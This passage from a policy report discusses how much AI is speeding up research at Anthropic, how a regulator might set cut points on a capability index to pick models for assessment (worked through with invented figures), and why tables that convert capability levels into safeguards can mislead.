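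Ryan Greenblatt disputed the productivity argument in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic hadn't explained what its staff meant by four times as productive. If they meant that AI was as useful as working four times as fast at everything, Greenblatt estimated that overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling it would take a speed-up of about 5.3 times, far less than the fortyfold that Anthropic's estimate implied. The calculation assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from better methods and one-third from larger training runs, and that speeding up staff by a factor *s* speeds up work on methods by *s*^0.55:

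⅔ × 5.3^0.55 + ⅓ ≈ 2

Greenblatt also thought Anthropic had the argument about timing backwards. If weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up even more. But Greenblatt doubted that staff were working four times as fast and guessed that the true speedup was about 1.55 times.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate how much each researcher's output had risen. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half their time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic formula implies that each researcher's output rose by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, around 2.5, because AI may write longer code than people do or code that hardly matters. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree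 with the analysis.

With Greenblatt's exponent, a 2.8-fold rise would speed up research by a factor of about 1.8. Both critics therefore put the acceleration below 2, and Anthropic's conclusion was probably right. But their figures leave a much narrower margin than Anthropic's did. The best evidence for Anthropic's view is also the hardest to check, because the company shared details of the human research advances only with external reviewers.

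The index was useful because it prompted these questions, but it wasn't enough to answer them. Kaplan later suggested tracking AI's effect on research alongside overall capability, which would address the cause more directly. But a rule that counts only AI's contribution can still miss much of the speedup in research. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would be about five times as fast by the time it reached Anthropic's threshold.

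Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which staff had tested separately. The index played no part in that decision either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* later combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into its own index and found a major advance in building exploits. An index like that could screen for one kind of danger.

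### Choosing the cut point

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, and 12 of them could seriously help someone make a weapon. Ten of the 12 are general models, and two are narrow programs that design toxins. A regulator uses a general index to decide which models need a full assessment. Each assessment takes one team four weeks, and we assume for now that it always gives the right answer.

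| Cut point | Models assessed | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Needless assessments | Team-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 80 |
| 140 | 50 | 9 | 3 | 41 | 200 |
| 130 | 90 | 10 | 2 | 80 | 360 |
| No screen | 200 | 12 | 0 | 188 | 800 |

Lowering the line from 150 to 140 adds 30 assessments and finds three more dangerous models, or one for every ten assessments. Lowering it again to 130 adds 40 assessments and finds only one more. Whether those 40 assessments are worthwhile depends on how much harm that model could do and what else the teams could be testing.

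In practice, testers also miss some dangerous models. A regulator with a line at 140 tests nine of the 12. If testers recognise 90% of the dangerous models they see, the regulator finds about eight of the 12 (0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5%). Better testing could raise that to nine, but it can't find the three models that never reach the testers.

The right cut point changes too. If next year's models all score 10 points higher, a cut point of 140 will send 90 of them to assessment instead of 50. A regulator that hired teams for 200 weeks of work would need enough for 360 weeks. It could keep the workload steady by raising the cut point to 150, but only if the extra 10 points hadn't made more models dangerous.

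### Narrow systems that never reach the testers

The two toxin designers, like other narrow programs, rank below even the lowest line in the example. The regulator could find them by assessing every model, but that would take 110 more assessments than setting the line at 130.

Adding a screen for certain kinds of training data would take much less work. Suppose five of the 200 models were trained mainly on biological or chemical data, including both models that design toxins, and none of the five scores above 140. If the regulator assesses those five as well as every model above 140, it carries out 55 assessments and finds 11 of the 12 dangerous models.

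European law has a gap of this kind. Its rules on systemic risk cover only general-purpose models, which must show "significant generality", according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*. A model that only designs toxins wouldn't qualify, however many operations its training took. The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, but only if they are general-purpose. Other laws may still restrict a toxin-design model.

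Microsoft's general benchmarks have the same weakness, though its planned move to direct tests could reduce it. Developers can also use biology benchmarks to compare a new model with one already judged safe, as in an example from the Frontier Model Forum. This works for language models that answer questions, but a program that outputs only protein sequences needs tests designed for it.

### When a conversion table would mislead

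A conversion table matches each descriptive level to a tier of safeguards, with no assessment in between. Morris and colleagues suggested a more selective version, which matches benchmark items to AI Safety Levels. The main attraction of a table is speed, because developers can look up their duties the same day a system is assigned a level. A regulator with too few testing teams might reasonably prefer this to a long queue for assessments.

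In the invented figures, automatically applying safeguards against weapons misuse to every model scoring at least 140 would miss the same three dangerous models as screening at 140. But the 41 harmless models that reached 140 would have to keep the safeguards, whereas screening would clear them after four weeks of tests.

A table can put the stronger protections on the wrong model, as with Larch and Alder, the hypothetical models from earlier sections. Larch is skilled with dangerous viruses. Alder gives bad advice on virus experiments but is better than Larch at nearly everything else.

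| Model | General level | Tier from the table | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 3 | Middle | Strict filters on virus questions |
| Alder | 4 | Strictest | Strong security for its weights, but no virus filters |

The table misleads here because the two models differ in the hazard the filters address. It could also become outdated. If most developers began removing virology from their training data, Level 4 would contain fewer dangerous models, but the table would still require the same filters until someone revised it. Matching numbers would add to the confusion, as they did with risk groups and biosafety levels.

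Microsoft's framework includes something close to a table for converting a model's autonomy into a risk level. A model is low risk if it can do only basic tasks, such as software jobs that take a person less than an hour, and medium risk if it can handle a few hours of work. It is high risk if it can do several days of general work, and critical if it can cheaply automate all of AI research. Low- and medium-risk models can be released under the ordinary rules, while high-risk and critical models need further review and protections.

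This table is more defensible than one based on general intelligence, because working for days without supervision is itself part of the danger. People also review the high and critical cases before choosing protections, so they can correct a rating that is too strict, but low ratings get no such review. The table also has a gap between "a few hours" and "multiple days", where a model that can do one full day's work would fall.

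Anthropic's July 2026 policy also pairs thresholds with protections, but each pairing starts from a particular danger, such as novel biological weapons. This avoids having to guess how dangerous a general AI level is, although each danger still requires testing.

A table based on general levels would mislead least if it set only minimum protections, broad ones that suit almost any very capable model. Testers would then add safeguards for the hazards they found, so Larch would get its virus filters despite its lower level. If the table also set a maximum, Larch's developer could cite its Level 3 rating to refuse the filters.
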